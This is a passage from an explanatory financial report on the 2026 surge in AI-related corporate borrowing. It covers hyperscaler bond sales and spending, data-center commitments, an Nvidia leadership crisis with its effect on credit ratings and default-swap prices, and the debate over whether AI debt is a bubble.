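| Alphabet | $20 billion | $25 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | None |
| Oracle | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| Microsoft | None | None |
| **Total** | **$107 billion** | **$61 billion** |

Amazon's $25 billion sale in July accounts for nearly all of what it borrowed after June. The five companies together sold about $18 billion of dollar bonds a month in the first half of the year and about $12 billion a month after that. Including bonds in other currencies and Oracle's November bonds, Brill's total for the year is about $239 billion, close to BNP Paribas's forecast of $250 billion.

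### Did lenders ask for more?

Spreads barely rose across the market as a whole. Brill puts the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November and writes that the heavy supply had not affected the broader market. According to 金融界, the US Federal Reserve also found little change in investment-grade spreads in its November financial stability report, and a slight rise in high-yield spreads.

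High Treasury yields help to explain why. Investment-grade yields were higher than they had been for about 80% of the past decade, even though spreads were narrow. An insurer that needs to earn 5% to pay its customers cares more about the total yield than the spread, so it keeps buying.

Amazon's longest bonds carried a spread of about 125 basis points in July, close to what it had paid in March. But orders had halved, so Amazon had less room to borrow more without paying a higher spread.

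Lenders therefore charged more mainly to companies that couldn't pay for their data centers with their own cash. They also began to ask for better terms. Brill reports that they prefer finished projects to ones under construction, and want stronger leases, more collateral and faster amortization, meaning the borrower repays some of the principal each year instead of all of it at the end. Early repayment matters for data centers because their chips lose value quickly.

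Brill has an interest in the outcome because Invesco's funds may hold these companies' bonds. Brill expects that borrowers will have to offer more, and so is keeping cash ready.

### Capital spending and negative free cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined spending plans for 2026 during the year. The total rose from more than $630 billion in February, according to Fortune (2026), to about $740 billion by October, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The table compares the October plans with what each company spent in 2025. Microsoft's 2025 figure was calculated by subtracting the other three companies' spending from the four-company total of about $410 billion.

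| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $132 billion | About $220 billion | 67% |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | Up to $205 billion | 124% |
| Microsoft | About $115 billion | About $170 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $72 billion | Up to $145 billion | 101% |

Oracle's plan, which runs to May 2027, was for up to $95 billion when it published it in June.

Meta's free cash flow in the second quarter was 91% lower than a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. By October both Meta and Alphabet had negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Past trends pointed to roughly this result. If Alphabet's operating cash flow grew in 2026 at the 23% a year that Epoch AI had measured, it would reach

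$164.7 billion × 1.23 ≈ $203 billion

which is slightly less than the $205 billion Alphabet might spend. The same sum for Meta gives $142 billion of cash against up to $145 billion of spending.

A company has negative free cash flow when it spends more on buildings and equipment than its business brings in. It has to cover the difference by drawing on savings, borrowing, or selling shares or other assets. Such a company can still be very profitable. Alphabet and Meta both began 2026 with large savings, so neither was in danger of running out of cash.

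These companies no longer have cash left over to repay debt, and any dividends and buybacks add to the amount they have to find elsewhere.

Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If they covered the whole gap with bonds, they would need to sell almost as many in 2027 as in 2026, before paying any dividends. The forecast assumes capital spending will grow more slowly. Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC Capital, saw "basically no end in sight" to that growth in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026).

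Brill also argues that the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their EBITDA (profit before interest, taxes, and the yearly charge for wear on buildings and equipment) has grown by $323 billion. The companies added only about $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA, which is reassuring in one way. But EBITDA leaves out the cost of the chips and data centers they are borrowing to pay for.

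Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the spending to the early years of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon invested in AWS for years before customers arrived, and AWS now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. The Next Web points out that AWS cost a small fraction of what the industry is spending now, so Amazon could have survived AWS failing much more easily.

### Why a commitment is not a debt

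By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The count covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Bloomberg's count in the summer was nearly $2.4 trillion.

Two other counts also come to about $3 trillion, but they cover different companies. Morgan Stanley's count covers seven companies, including Nvidia, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's count also covers seven companies, whose leases, contracts and guarantees have grown faster than their debt.

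| Who counted | What the count covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, October | Future spending by five companies | Over $3 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, August | Commitments by seven companies that are not on their balance sheets | About $3 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, November | Leases yet to begin, contracts and guarantees at seven companies | Over $3 trillion |
| Bank of England, November | Hyperscalers' debt and commitments together | Just over $4 trillion |

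A debt is money that a company has already received and must repay, while a commitment is a promise to pay for something that it has yet to receive. The tenant of a planned data center normally owes no rent if the developer never finishes it, and otherwise gets a building that it can use or perhaps sublet. Companies can also cancel or renegotiate some orders, usually for a fee.

The totals also add up payments decades apart as if they were all due today. A 30-year lease at $3 billion a year, for example, would add $90 billion to a count of commitments, but at an interest rate of 5% the payments would be worth only about $46 billion today. The Federal Reserve warns that its figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable with on-balance-sheet debt" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*).

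Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from the seven companies' filings. Most of the total is the companies' own leases and orders, and only about 4%, or roughly $120 billion, is guarantees for other companies. Nvidia probably accounts for most of those guarantees, since its own had a maximum of $118 billion in October.

Lease commitments can still hurt a company much as debt does, because it can't cut its rent the way it can cut next year's building plans. If the company goes bankrupt, though, US law limits the landlord's claim for future rent, usually to between one and three years' worth, while a bondholder can claim the whole principal.

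Project companies have often borrowed against their tenants' commitments. The Bank of England notes that long-term contracts give these companies a stream of expected income, which helps them sell bonds, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Adding a tenant's commitments to the project company's debt therefore counts the same data center twice.

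### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

AI developers rent most of their computing power, so their largest obligations are contracts with cloud companies and other suppliers. In a securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

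Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. The commitments therefore equal

$895 billion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 13 years of revenue

The five companies in Bloomberg's count have commitments worth about five years of their 2025 operating cash flow. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so it had no profit to pay for more.

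Whether Anthropic can meet these commitments depends almost entirely on how fast it grows. Its revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier and 47% higher than in the previous quarter. If it grew by 47% in each of the next four quarters, the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. But quarterly growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before. If revenue stopped growing and the payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, more than its annual revenue.

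Lenders to other companies share this risk. SpaceX, for example, needs the income from its $45 billion contract with Anthropic to help pay for its AI data centers. Cloud companies that rent or build data centers to serve Anthropic have their own commitments for the same capacity, so part of the $895 billion overlaps with Bloomberg's $3 trillion.

### The total by October 2026

Hyperscalers and data-center developers had sold almost $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). They accounted for about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide, including sales by governments and banks. Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest seller of bonds.

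The Federal Reserve's broader count of debt for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The count includes public bond sales and Rule 144A bonds, which companies sell to large institutions without registering them with the SEC. It excludes deals negotiated privately between a borrower and a few lenders, so it probably omits SpaceX's $40 billion of private credit. EconoTimes reports a market estimate of $599 billion for 2026, which uses a different definition.

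EconoTimes's highest estimate for the five hyperscalers' own bonds is $296 billion, less than half of the Federal Reserve's total. Morgan Stanley counted $236 billion of AI debt by the end of May. The Federal Reserve's and Morgan Stanley's counts include different things, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that other borrowers sped up while the hyperscalers slowed down.

By the Federal Reserve's count, advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the bonds that investment-grade companies outside finance sold in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Investors held more than $1.1 trillion of public debt of this kind in October.

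## The November 2026 leadership crisis and Nvidia's credit

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 and got the job back eleven days later. In between, Nvidia announced record revenue, newspapers reported that regulators were examining its accounts, and its shares fell 14% in one day. On 25 November S&P warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating.

Lenders had been worried about Nvidia since July, mainly because of its financing deals. Insuring its debt against default cost more the day before Huang resigned than six days afterward.

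### Huang's resignation and return

Huang's resignation took effect immediately, as Barrett reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Huang had run Nvidia for 33 years, and the company had no formal succession plan.

The resignation followed reports about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a technology executive. Dina's *SEC examines Nvidia's accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect Alice Huang of being a Chinese spy and that China denies this. There were also questions about whether the relationship had played a part in the alleged diversion of Nvidia's chips to China, according to the Austrian news report *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (trend, 2026). Nobody has proved either allegation.

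On 25 November the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials had found no evidence that the Chinese government directed Alice Huang to spy on Nvidia's chief executive. That finding does not show whether anyone sent chips to China in breach of US export rules. That question matters more to lenders because a breach could lead to fines or tighter limits on what Nvidia can sell.

On 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter. By the next day, the board had refused to reinstate Huang and the interim chief executive was saying that business continued as usual, according to a headline on 每经网 (2026), a Chinese business news site.

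Nvidia's shares fell 14% on Friday, 20 November, after Reuters reported new details of the accounting inquiry. Dina writes that by then they had lost $2.6 trillion in value in seven weeks. That slide began more than a month before Huang resigned, so his resignation explains only part of it.

On Monday, 23 November, the board voted unanimously to rehire Huang, less than a week after saying it did not intend to. The shares rose more than 30% that day, according to 郑 (2026), in *两大信用评级机构最新发声！英伟达标普信用评级或90天内下调*, a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A 30% rise after a 14% fall gives

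0.86 × 1.30 ≈ 1.12

so the shares closed at least 12% higher than before Friday's fall. They then dropped on each of the next two days.

President Trump had said publicly that he wanted Huang to apologize and return, and afterward said he had persuaded the board. Huang denied this and said the directors had gathered the facts and decided for themselves. Senator Cory Booker asked Nvidia for information about the administration's contacts with the board, and Huang was due to appear at a Senate hearing on 3 December.

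### What is known about the accounting inquiry

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November that the SEC had opened a civil investigation that was looking at, among other things, whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. Three days later, two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that SEC enforcement staff were examining potential accounting issues. A source told the New York Times that the investigation was at an early stage and might not lead to civil charges.

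Neither Reuters nor the New York Times could say which accounting issues the SEC was examining. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and Nvidia did not respond to either organization. Many SEC investigations end without enforcement action, and opening one is not a finding of wrongdoing.

Both news organizations pointed to a change in how Nvidia reports revenue by country. It used to assign each sale to the country of the customer's billing address. In 2025 it switched to the country of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the list of countries. Revenue booked through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion when Nvidia stopped disclosing it, according to the Financial Times.

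The New York Times says Nvidia made the change after its October 2025 report on Megaspeed, a Singapore company where Alice Huang had been an executive. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The timing doesn't show why Nvidia made the change. A company may pay its bills in one country for equipment it uses in another, so the location of its headquarters can better indicate who is buying the chips, though it doesn't show where the chips end up either.

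Suppose an American company paid for $1 billion of chips through an office in Singapore. Nvidia would count the sale as Singaporean under the old method and as American under the new one. Its total revenue, profit and cash would be the same either way, so the change alone would not reduce the money available to repay lenders.

Lenders would have more to worry about if the new method hid sales that broke export rules, or if the SEC found mistakes in the revenue and profit figures themselves. S&P relies on companies' accounts without auditing them, so it would have to reconsider the figures behind its rating. Buyers of the June bonds might also have a legal claim, because they relied on a prospectus based on Nvidia's published accounts, and US law lets investors sue over material misstatements in a prospectus.

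Nvidia could easily afford a large civil penalty. A $1 billion fine would equal about four days of free cash flow, even at the July quarter's reduced pace.

### S&P's warning of 25 November

S&P put its AA ratings of Nvidia and the company's senior unsecured notes on CreditWatch negative and said it could lower them within 90 days, or by about 23 February 2027. According to trend, a downgrade was very likely. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *S&P Warns Nvidia's Board May Be Compromised* (2026), wrote only that S&P could downgrade Nvidia, which is closer to what a CreditWatch listing means.

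S&P was mainly concerned about the board. It said that some directors had served so long that they might have lost their independence, and that Nvidia's governance might not have kept pace with its growth. S&P said in a statement that Huang's departure and return "does not sufficiently answer our questions" about how the board enforces the code of conduct for executives (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch Over Governance*).

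S&P also criticized Nvidia's lack of a succession plan. The company depends heavily on Huang, a problem analysts call "key man" risk. The South Korean news report *경영진 감독 부실” 칼 빼 든 S&P... 엔비디아, 신용등급 강등 ‘초읽기’* (김, 2026) adds that S&P questioned Nvidia's internal controls and its handling of political risks in China.

Noteholders depend on Nvidia's board more than usual because the terms of the June notes don't limit the company's borrowing. The directors are therefore the main check on a chief executive who wants to borrow or guarantee much more. The guarantees for OpenAI's leases alone could cost up to $105 billion, more than three times what Nvidia owes on its notes. But directors normally answer to shareholders, and even a fully independent board might approve a deal that shareholders like but lenders oppose.

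The board may have changed its mind because Trump persuaded the directors, which would mean they gave in to outside pressure on their most important decision. Huang's account implies instead that they learned something within a few days that changed a decision they had already announced. Even if S&P accepted that account, it could still ask why the board hadn't gathered the facts first.

Nvidia has set up a standing committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to *什么信号？穆迪下调英伟达评级展望* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. This could answer some of S&P's questions about China. The succession problem looks harder to solve by February. According to 郑, Huang rejected the idea of a succession plan at a staff meeting after returning, saying Nvidia had built a team that didn't need one and that a plan would create unnecessary layers.

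### Why S&P expected a cut of at most one step

S&P expected to lower Nvidia's rating by no more than one step, to AA-minus, unless investigations or new disclosures damaged the company's reputation or business prospects. This limit is consistent with S&P's method, which starts with a company's business and finances and then adjusts for other matters, including governance. Nvidia's business and finances were still very strong, but S&P can lower a rating by one step because of a weak board, even if the company's debt has not increased.

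The exception covers the accounting inquiry and the export allegations. If either led to lost sales or restated profits, S&P would have to reassess the business and finances themselves, and the one-step limit would no longer apply.

A cut to AA-minus would only undo the upgrade of 11 June. Nvidia would still be six steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, so few funds would have to sell its bonds. Oracle is in a much weaker position because its bonds are rated one step above speculative grade.

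Nvidia's short-term borrowing would probably cost no more either. When S&P raised the main rating from AA-minus in June, it kept the short-term rating at A-1+, according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia therefore had S&P's highest short-term rating when its main rating was AA-minus, and would probably keep it if S&P cut the main rating by one step.

A change in Nvidia's credit rating would not affect the interest on the June notes. It might affect the cost of the next bond sale, but one notch makes little difference near the top of the rating scale.

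### Moody's saw Huang's return differently

Moody's had changed the outlook on Nvidia's Aa1 rating from positive to stable a week earlier, on 18 November, when Huang was out of office. It said an upgrade was unlikely in the next 12 to 18 months. El Financiero's *Nvidia pierde perspectiva positiva en su calificación crediticia tras salida de Huang* (2026) reports that Moody's was unsure what the departure meant for Nvidia's strategy and financial policies.

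Raj Joshi, a senior vice president at Moody's, said Nvidia's growth strategy depended on a large network of relationships across the AI industry. A new chief executive might be unable to keep that network together or want to change the strategy. Joshi also said that government investigations could distract managers and that a proposed Commerce Department rule could hurt sales. The rule would increase scrutiny of customers who use advanced chips remotely through cloud companies.

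Moody's still called Nvidia's finances extremely strong and affirmed its top short-term rating, Prime-1. It expected Nvidia to keep returning about half of its free cash flow to shareholders over the long term.

When Huang came back, Moody's said this reduced near-term uncertainty and removed the risk of appointing a new leader. The agency left the rating and outlook unchanged, so Nvidia did not regain its positive outlook.

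| Agency | At the June sale | 18 November | 25 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Aa1, positive outlook | Aa1, stable outlook | Aa1, stable outlook |
| S&P | AA, stable outlook | AA, stable outlook | AA, CreditWatch negative |

Moody's and S&P agree on most of the facts. Both think Nvidia depends too much on one person, and Moody's also said on 25 November that the governance problems remained. But Moody's gave more weight to what Huang does for the business, while S&P gave more to how the board had handled him. If S&P cuts its rating to AA-minus, that rating will be two steps below Moody's instead of one.

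### Insuring Nvidia's debt became more expensive before the crisis

Credit default swaps on Nvidia have traded actively only since November 2025. On 27 July 2026 the price of five-year protection had its largest intraday rise until then, climbing about 14 basis points to a record of about 82, according to 财联社's *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt costs about $82,000 a year.

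The cause was a series of deals worth more than $750 billion combined. Nvidia had announced a plan worth more than $500 billion with the parent company of the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix, and was discussing guarantees of up to $250 billion for OpenAI. Critics said Nvidia was financing its own customers. Huang called that argument "ridiculous", according to *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026).

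The $750 billion figure greatly exaggerated what Nvidia could lose. Most of it was the headline value of a partnership, not a promise to cover someone else's debts. The guarantees Nvidia agreed to in August were also less than half the size of those discussed in July.

Still, lenders' view of Nvidia had changed quickly. In June it had borrowed at narrower spreads than Alphabet. On a day in July when Alphabet's credit default swaps reached a record 67 basis points, Nvidia's cost more, according to 龙 in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*. Oracle's cost 215 basis points, up from 144 at the start of the year.

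The price for Nvidia had reached about 141 basis points by 11 November, the day before Huang resigned, and was 121 a week later. 财联社 reports that traders thought Huang's departure might limit how much Nvidia borrowed.

If Huang's ambitious deals succeed, shareholders get most of the benefit, while lenders get only their interest. A more cautious chief executive could therefore be bad for the shares but good for the bonds, which would explain why protection against default became cheaper in a week when Moody's lowered its outlook. Huang's return on 23 November may have pushed the price of protection back up for the same reason.

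### What the swap prices imply about default

Traders usually assume that senior unsecured lenders would lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default. If the yearly fee only just covers the expected loss, then at 121 basis points

yearly chance of default ≈ 1.21% ÷ 0.60 ≈ 2.0%

and the chance of at least one default in five years is

1 − (1 − 0.020)⁵ ≈ 10%

The table applies the same method to other dates. Its first row uses the spread on Nvidia's new five-year notes in June, because a bond's spread and a default swap of the same length pay investors for much the same risk.

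| Date | Price (basis points) | Implied chance in one year | Implied chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June, five-year notes | 35 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 27 July, swaps at their peak | 82 | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| 11 November, swaps | About 141 | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| 18 November, swaps | 121 | 2.0% | 9.7% |

These probabilities are almost certainly much too high. In S&P's records, the five-year default rate is 0.41% for companies rated A-minus, three steps below AA-minus, and 2.31% for those rated BBB-minus, the lowest investment-grade rating. Taken literally, the November prices imply that Nvidia is at least four times as likely to default as a typical BBB-minus company.

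Working backward shows how little of the price has to do with expected losses. A five-year default rate of 0.41% is about 0.08% a year. If lenders lose 60% in a default, the expected loss is

0.082% × 0.60 ≈ 0.05% a year

or 5 basis points. Even at the BBB-minus default rate, it would be only about 28. The buyer of protection on 18 November paid 121.

Most of the rest pays sellers for taking the risk. Nvidia would probably default only in a severe AI slump, when sellers would also be losing money on many other investments, so they want to be paid much more than the average loss. Some sellers may also worry that Nvidia's past is a poor guide, since no company has ever grown this fast while guaranteeing so much of its customers' rent. That concern is reasonable, and historical default rates could understate Nvidia's risk.

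Buyers can push up the price of swaps on Nvidia's debt without thinking that Nvidia is likely to default. A bank that has lent to a data center with an Nvidia guarantee may want protection in case Nvidia can't pay. An investor with loans to several small AI companies may find no swaps on those companies and buy Nvidia's instead, expecting the price to rise if the whole industry gets into trouble. A speculator may hope to resell the protection at a higher price a month later.

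The implied chance of default also depends on the assumed loss. If lenders lost 80 cents on the dollar instead of 60, the same price of 121 basis points would imply a five-year chance of default of about 7%. The change in the price is therefore more informative than its level. Protection cost roughly 70% more on 11 November than at the July peak, so investors had become considerably more worried about Nvidia, even if a default was still very unlikely.

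### What holders of the June bonds could lose

An investor who bought the notes in June can lose money if yields rise, even without a default. The loss depends mostly on which notes the investor bought. The table shows roughly how much $1,000 of notes would have lost in value if their yield had risen right after the sale.

| Rise in yield | Notes due 2028 | Notes due 2036 | Notes due 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
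| 0.25 percentage points | $5 | $19 | $35 |
| 0.50 percentage points | $9 | $38 | $68 |
| 1.00 percentage point | $19 | $74 | $130 |

The thirty-year notes have a duration of about 14, but a one-percentage-point rise in yields would lower their price by about 13%, slightly less than the duration implies.

Holders had probably lost much of this before the leadership crisis. The market value of Nvidia's notes at the end of July suggested that the new ones had fallen by 3% or 4% on average. A rise in yields of about half a percentage point on every tranche would cause a fall of that size, and would have cut the price of the thirty-year notes by about 7%, to around $931.

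The price of default protection rose another 39 basis points between the July peak and 18 November. If the spread on the thirty-year notes had widened by the same amount and Treasury yields had stayed at their July level, the yield would have been about 0.9 percentage points higher than at the sale. The notes would then have been worth about $882, a loss of 12%.

That estimate probably overstates the part of the loss due to Nvidia's credit. Swap prices also reflect demand from people hedging other AI investments, and a thirty-year spread often moves less than a five-year one when investors are worried about the next few years. A change in Treasury yields could have made the total loss larger or smaller.

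Interest offset some of the price loss. A holder of $1,000 of the thirty-year notes earned about $23 between 18 June and 18 November. Someone who sold at $882 would have lost about $94 overall, and someone who sold at $931 about $45.

A lower price may matter little to an insurer that plans to hold the notes until 2056 to cover payments due then. But it matters a great deal to a fund whose investors can withdraw their money at any time, because the fund may have to sell while the price is down.

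### Why default remained unlikely

From December 2026 to the end of June 2028, Nvidia must pay its noteholders about $2.7 billion of interest and $4.75 billion of principal. The total of about $7.5 billion is less than a seventh of the $56.6 billion of cash and debt securities it held in July. Neither a downgrade nor a change of chief executive allows noteholders to demand early repayment.

Nvidia's shares were also still worth far more than its debts, so it could raise money by selling new shares if it had to. trend reported that a fall of just over 7% during trading on 25 November would erase more than $250 billion, which implies that the company was worth around $3.5 trillion. That is more than 100 times what it owed on its notes, even after the autumn's losses. The shares recovered some ground that day and closed 3.9% lower. Other chip companies fell too, so S&P's warning probably wasn't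 the only cause.

The crisis could lead to a default only if customers stopped buying, or the government blocked a large share of Nvidia's sales, while the company still owed suppliers for parts it no longer needed. With $390 billion of supply commitments, Nvidia could then use up its reserves quickly. Nothing investigators had made public by late November pointed to losses on that scale. A noteholder who sold that month was far more likely to lose money because the notes had fallen in price than because Nvidia had missed a payment.

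## The argument over a bubble in AI debt

In a debt bubble, narrowly defined, borrowers can repay only if prices or revenues keep rising, and lenders accept spreads too low to cover the risk that the rise will stop. People often use the term for any rapid rise in borrowing, which makes claims of a bubble hard to check.

A debt bubble needs both risky borrowers and lenders who charge too little for the risk. Lending to a start-up at 15% is risky, but the lender has charged for the risk. A rich company that borrows at a tiny spread is usually a safe borrower, even if the lender could have asked for more.

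One can check the first part by assuming that revenue stays at its present level and seeing whether the borrower can still pay. A company that owes $500 million at 6% has to pay $30 million a year in interest. If it earns $80 million a year before interest, it can pay the interest and clear the debt in about eight years. If it earns only $20 million, it can't cover the interest, so it has to grow, sell something or borrow more. The economist Hyman Minsky called borrowing to pay interest "Ponzi finance", even when there was no fraud.

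The spread has to cover at least the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan lost in a default. Lenders should also want extra for taking the risk, as sellers of default swaps do.

### The case that the June sale was a symptom

Axios made this case the day after the sale. It described Nvidia's bonds as part of a wave of AI fundraising that was changing the stock and bond markets, and noted that Nvidia's expected capital spending had risen 150% in two years. Even very wealthy companies had "decided to take the money now".

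Nvidia's later accounts strengthen the argument, because they show that the company spent more on payments to shareholders and stakes in other companies, including some customers, than it generated in free cash flow. Investors who thought they were lending only to a chipmaker were therefore also helping to finance some of its customers.

Thirteen days after the sale, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, criticized this kind of circular financing in its annual report. According to 张's *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一*, BIS officials found the terms of such deals very opaque and saw a risk that borrowers had pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

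The terms of Nvidia's notes also fit the argument that AI debt is in a bubble, since lenders often relax their standards late in a boom. Investors had a few hours to decide, accepted spreads of 20 to 65 basis points, and got almost no covenants.

### The case that it was ordinary finance

Dina called the sale "a treasury move" by a company that did not need the cash. Axios ran a headline about a debt boom but described the new debt as "nothing to worry about". It put Nvidia's expected capital spending for the year at $7.95 billion, about 1% of what analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend.

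Nvidia also borrowed mostly long-term, so it doesn't depend on nervous lenders renewing short-term loans. It held more cash and debt securities than it owed.

The sale itself is better explained by Nvidia's strength as a borrower than by a bubble. Nvidia could repay its bonds from a few months' cash, so repayment doesn't depend on the boom continuing, and strong borrowers get weak covenants in quiet markets too. But Axios's comparison of capital spending misses the more important spending, which is on stakes in other companies. In the April quarter, Nvidia spent about fifteen times as much on those stakes as on its own buildings and equipment. They expose its lenders to the weaker parts of the AI industry, so the bonds' safety depends partly on companies the term sheet doesn't name.

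### What official institutions and credit analysts said

Official warnings became sharper during 2026. In January, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees wrote in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". They also noted that share prices had run far ahead of debt pricing, which suggests that lenders were less optimistic than shareholders.

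By June the BIS was more worried. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) says that investment in AI helped growth survive higher tariffs. But in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), it also compares the boom with earlier ones that "ended with an eventual reversal in investment" and brought on recessions. The BIS calculated that the five largest hyperscalers would spend more than $1 trillion over 2025 and 2026, and that this spending was outpacing their earnings and free cash flow.

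According to Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026), the BIS thought disappointing returns could lead investors to withdraw financing suddenly, causing a long slump in investment. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) reports that the BIS also expected that a fall in US shares would reduce wealth around the world, because these shares make up so much of the global stock market.

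According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the index made up about half the value of the world's listed shares. AI companies in the S&P 500 therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the world's stock market.

Their share of debt was much smaller but growing quickly. The five hyperscalers owed only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025 but accounted for over 15% of new sales by early May. AI companies made up 1% of a leading index of high-yield bonds at the end of 2025 and 41% of new high-yield sales in 2026, excluding refinancing. The Bank thought that the small stock of existing debt had contained the risk so far, but that this was "changing at pace".

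Bank of England staff also worked through a hypothetical crash in which US shares fall by 45% over six quarters and spreads on corporate bonds widen by 350 basis points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Wider spreads cause about half of that drop, more than the fall in shares does. UK banks had already passed tests that assumed worse damage to the economy.

In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) named an AI correction as one of three shocks that could sharply tighten financial conditions. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports the IMF's estimate that hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024. The same IMF report also found, however, that the core AI companies had been profitable so far and that the three shocks would not necessarily threaten stability on their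 own, according to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*.

Two weeks later, another BIS paper, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), found that companies were paying for a rising share of AI infrastructure with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others.

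Most of these warnings describe what would happen if AI revenue disappointed, with much less on how likely that is. Central banks also have good reason to warn early, since people blame them more for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never came. The change in tone is still informative, because the Bank of England and the BIS each became more worried as they saw more of the debt.

Credit analysts mostly worried about how much debt investors would have to absorb. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that strategists thought companies were giving too little notice of borrowing that would go on for years, which strained investors' portfolios. The Bank of England cites a Barclays forecast that hyperscalers would sell $240 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 to fund investment, while the six biggest US banks typically sell $150 billion to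 $170 billion of senior debt a year. JP Morgan expected technology to overtake banks as the largest sector of the dollar investment-grade market by the end of the year. A pension fund that tracks this market would then hold more debt from technology companies than from banks, regardless of its managers' view of AI.

### Nvidia can repay its bonds

After September 2026, Nvidia owed about $32.5 billion on its notes, with interest of about $355 million a quarter. Even in the weak July quarter, its free cash flow was $21.3 billion, or 60 times that interest. At that rate, Nvidia would need less than five months to generate enough cash to repay all the notes.

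Nvidia easily passes the frozen-revenue test. Even if its free cash flow fell by 90% from the July figure, it would still be six times the interest.

This answer relies on Nvidia's accounts, which US regulators are examining. WorldCom, an American telephone company, sold almost $12 billion of investment-grade bonds in May 2001, when its published profits looked ample. It went bankrupt fourteen months later, after admitting that it had overstated those profits by billions of dollars. No public evidence suggests that Nvidia has overstated its profits, and cash in the bank is much harder to fake than profit.

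The bonds are also small compared with Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments. Bankruptcy is almost impossible only while Nvidia can sell what it has promised to buy, so a lender who considers the bonds alone will underestimate the risk.

### Some of its customers can repay, and some need growth

The hyperscalers had enough cash flow to pay down their debt quickly if they chose to slow construction. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) put the debt of ten such companies at about $800 billion in April. The five largest had operating cash flow of about $577 billion in 2025. If those five stopped building, they could pay off the debts of all ten in under a year and a half.

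The hyperscalers couldn't stop their AI spending completely, because they have signed leases and orders for years ahead. But they could cut a lot, and next year's chips are the easiest thing to cut. Being able to cut spending makes them safe borrowers, but it also puts Nvidia's revenue at risk.

AI developers and the smaller cloud companies have less choice. The IMF reviewed 14 circular deals since 2023, which Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarize. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Even if every dollar of that funding went toward the promises, it would cover only

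($300 billion + $650 billion) ÷ $1,400 billion ≈ 68%

The other $450 billion has to come from the companies' own sales or from new investors. Stan adds that the companies receiving the money owe about $320 billion of the debt, and that a handful of them owe most of that.

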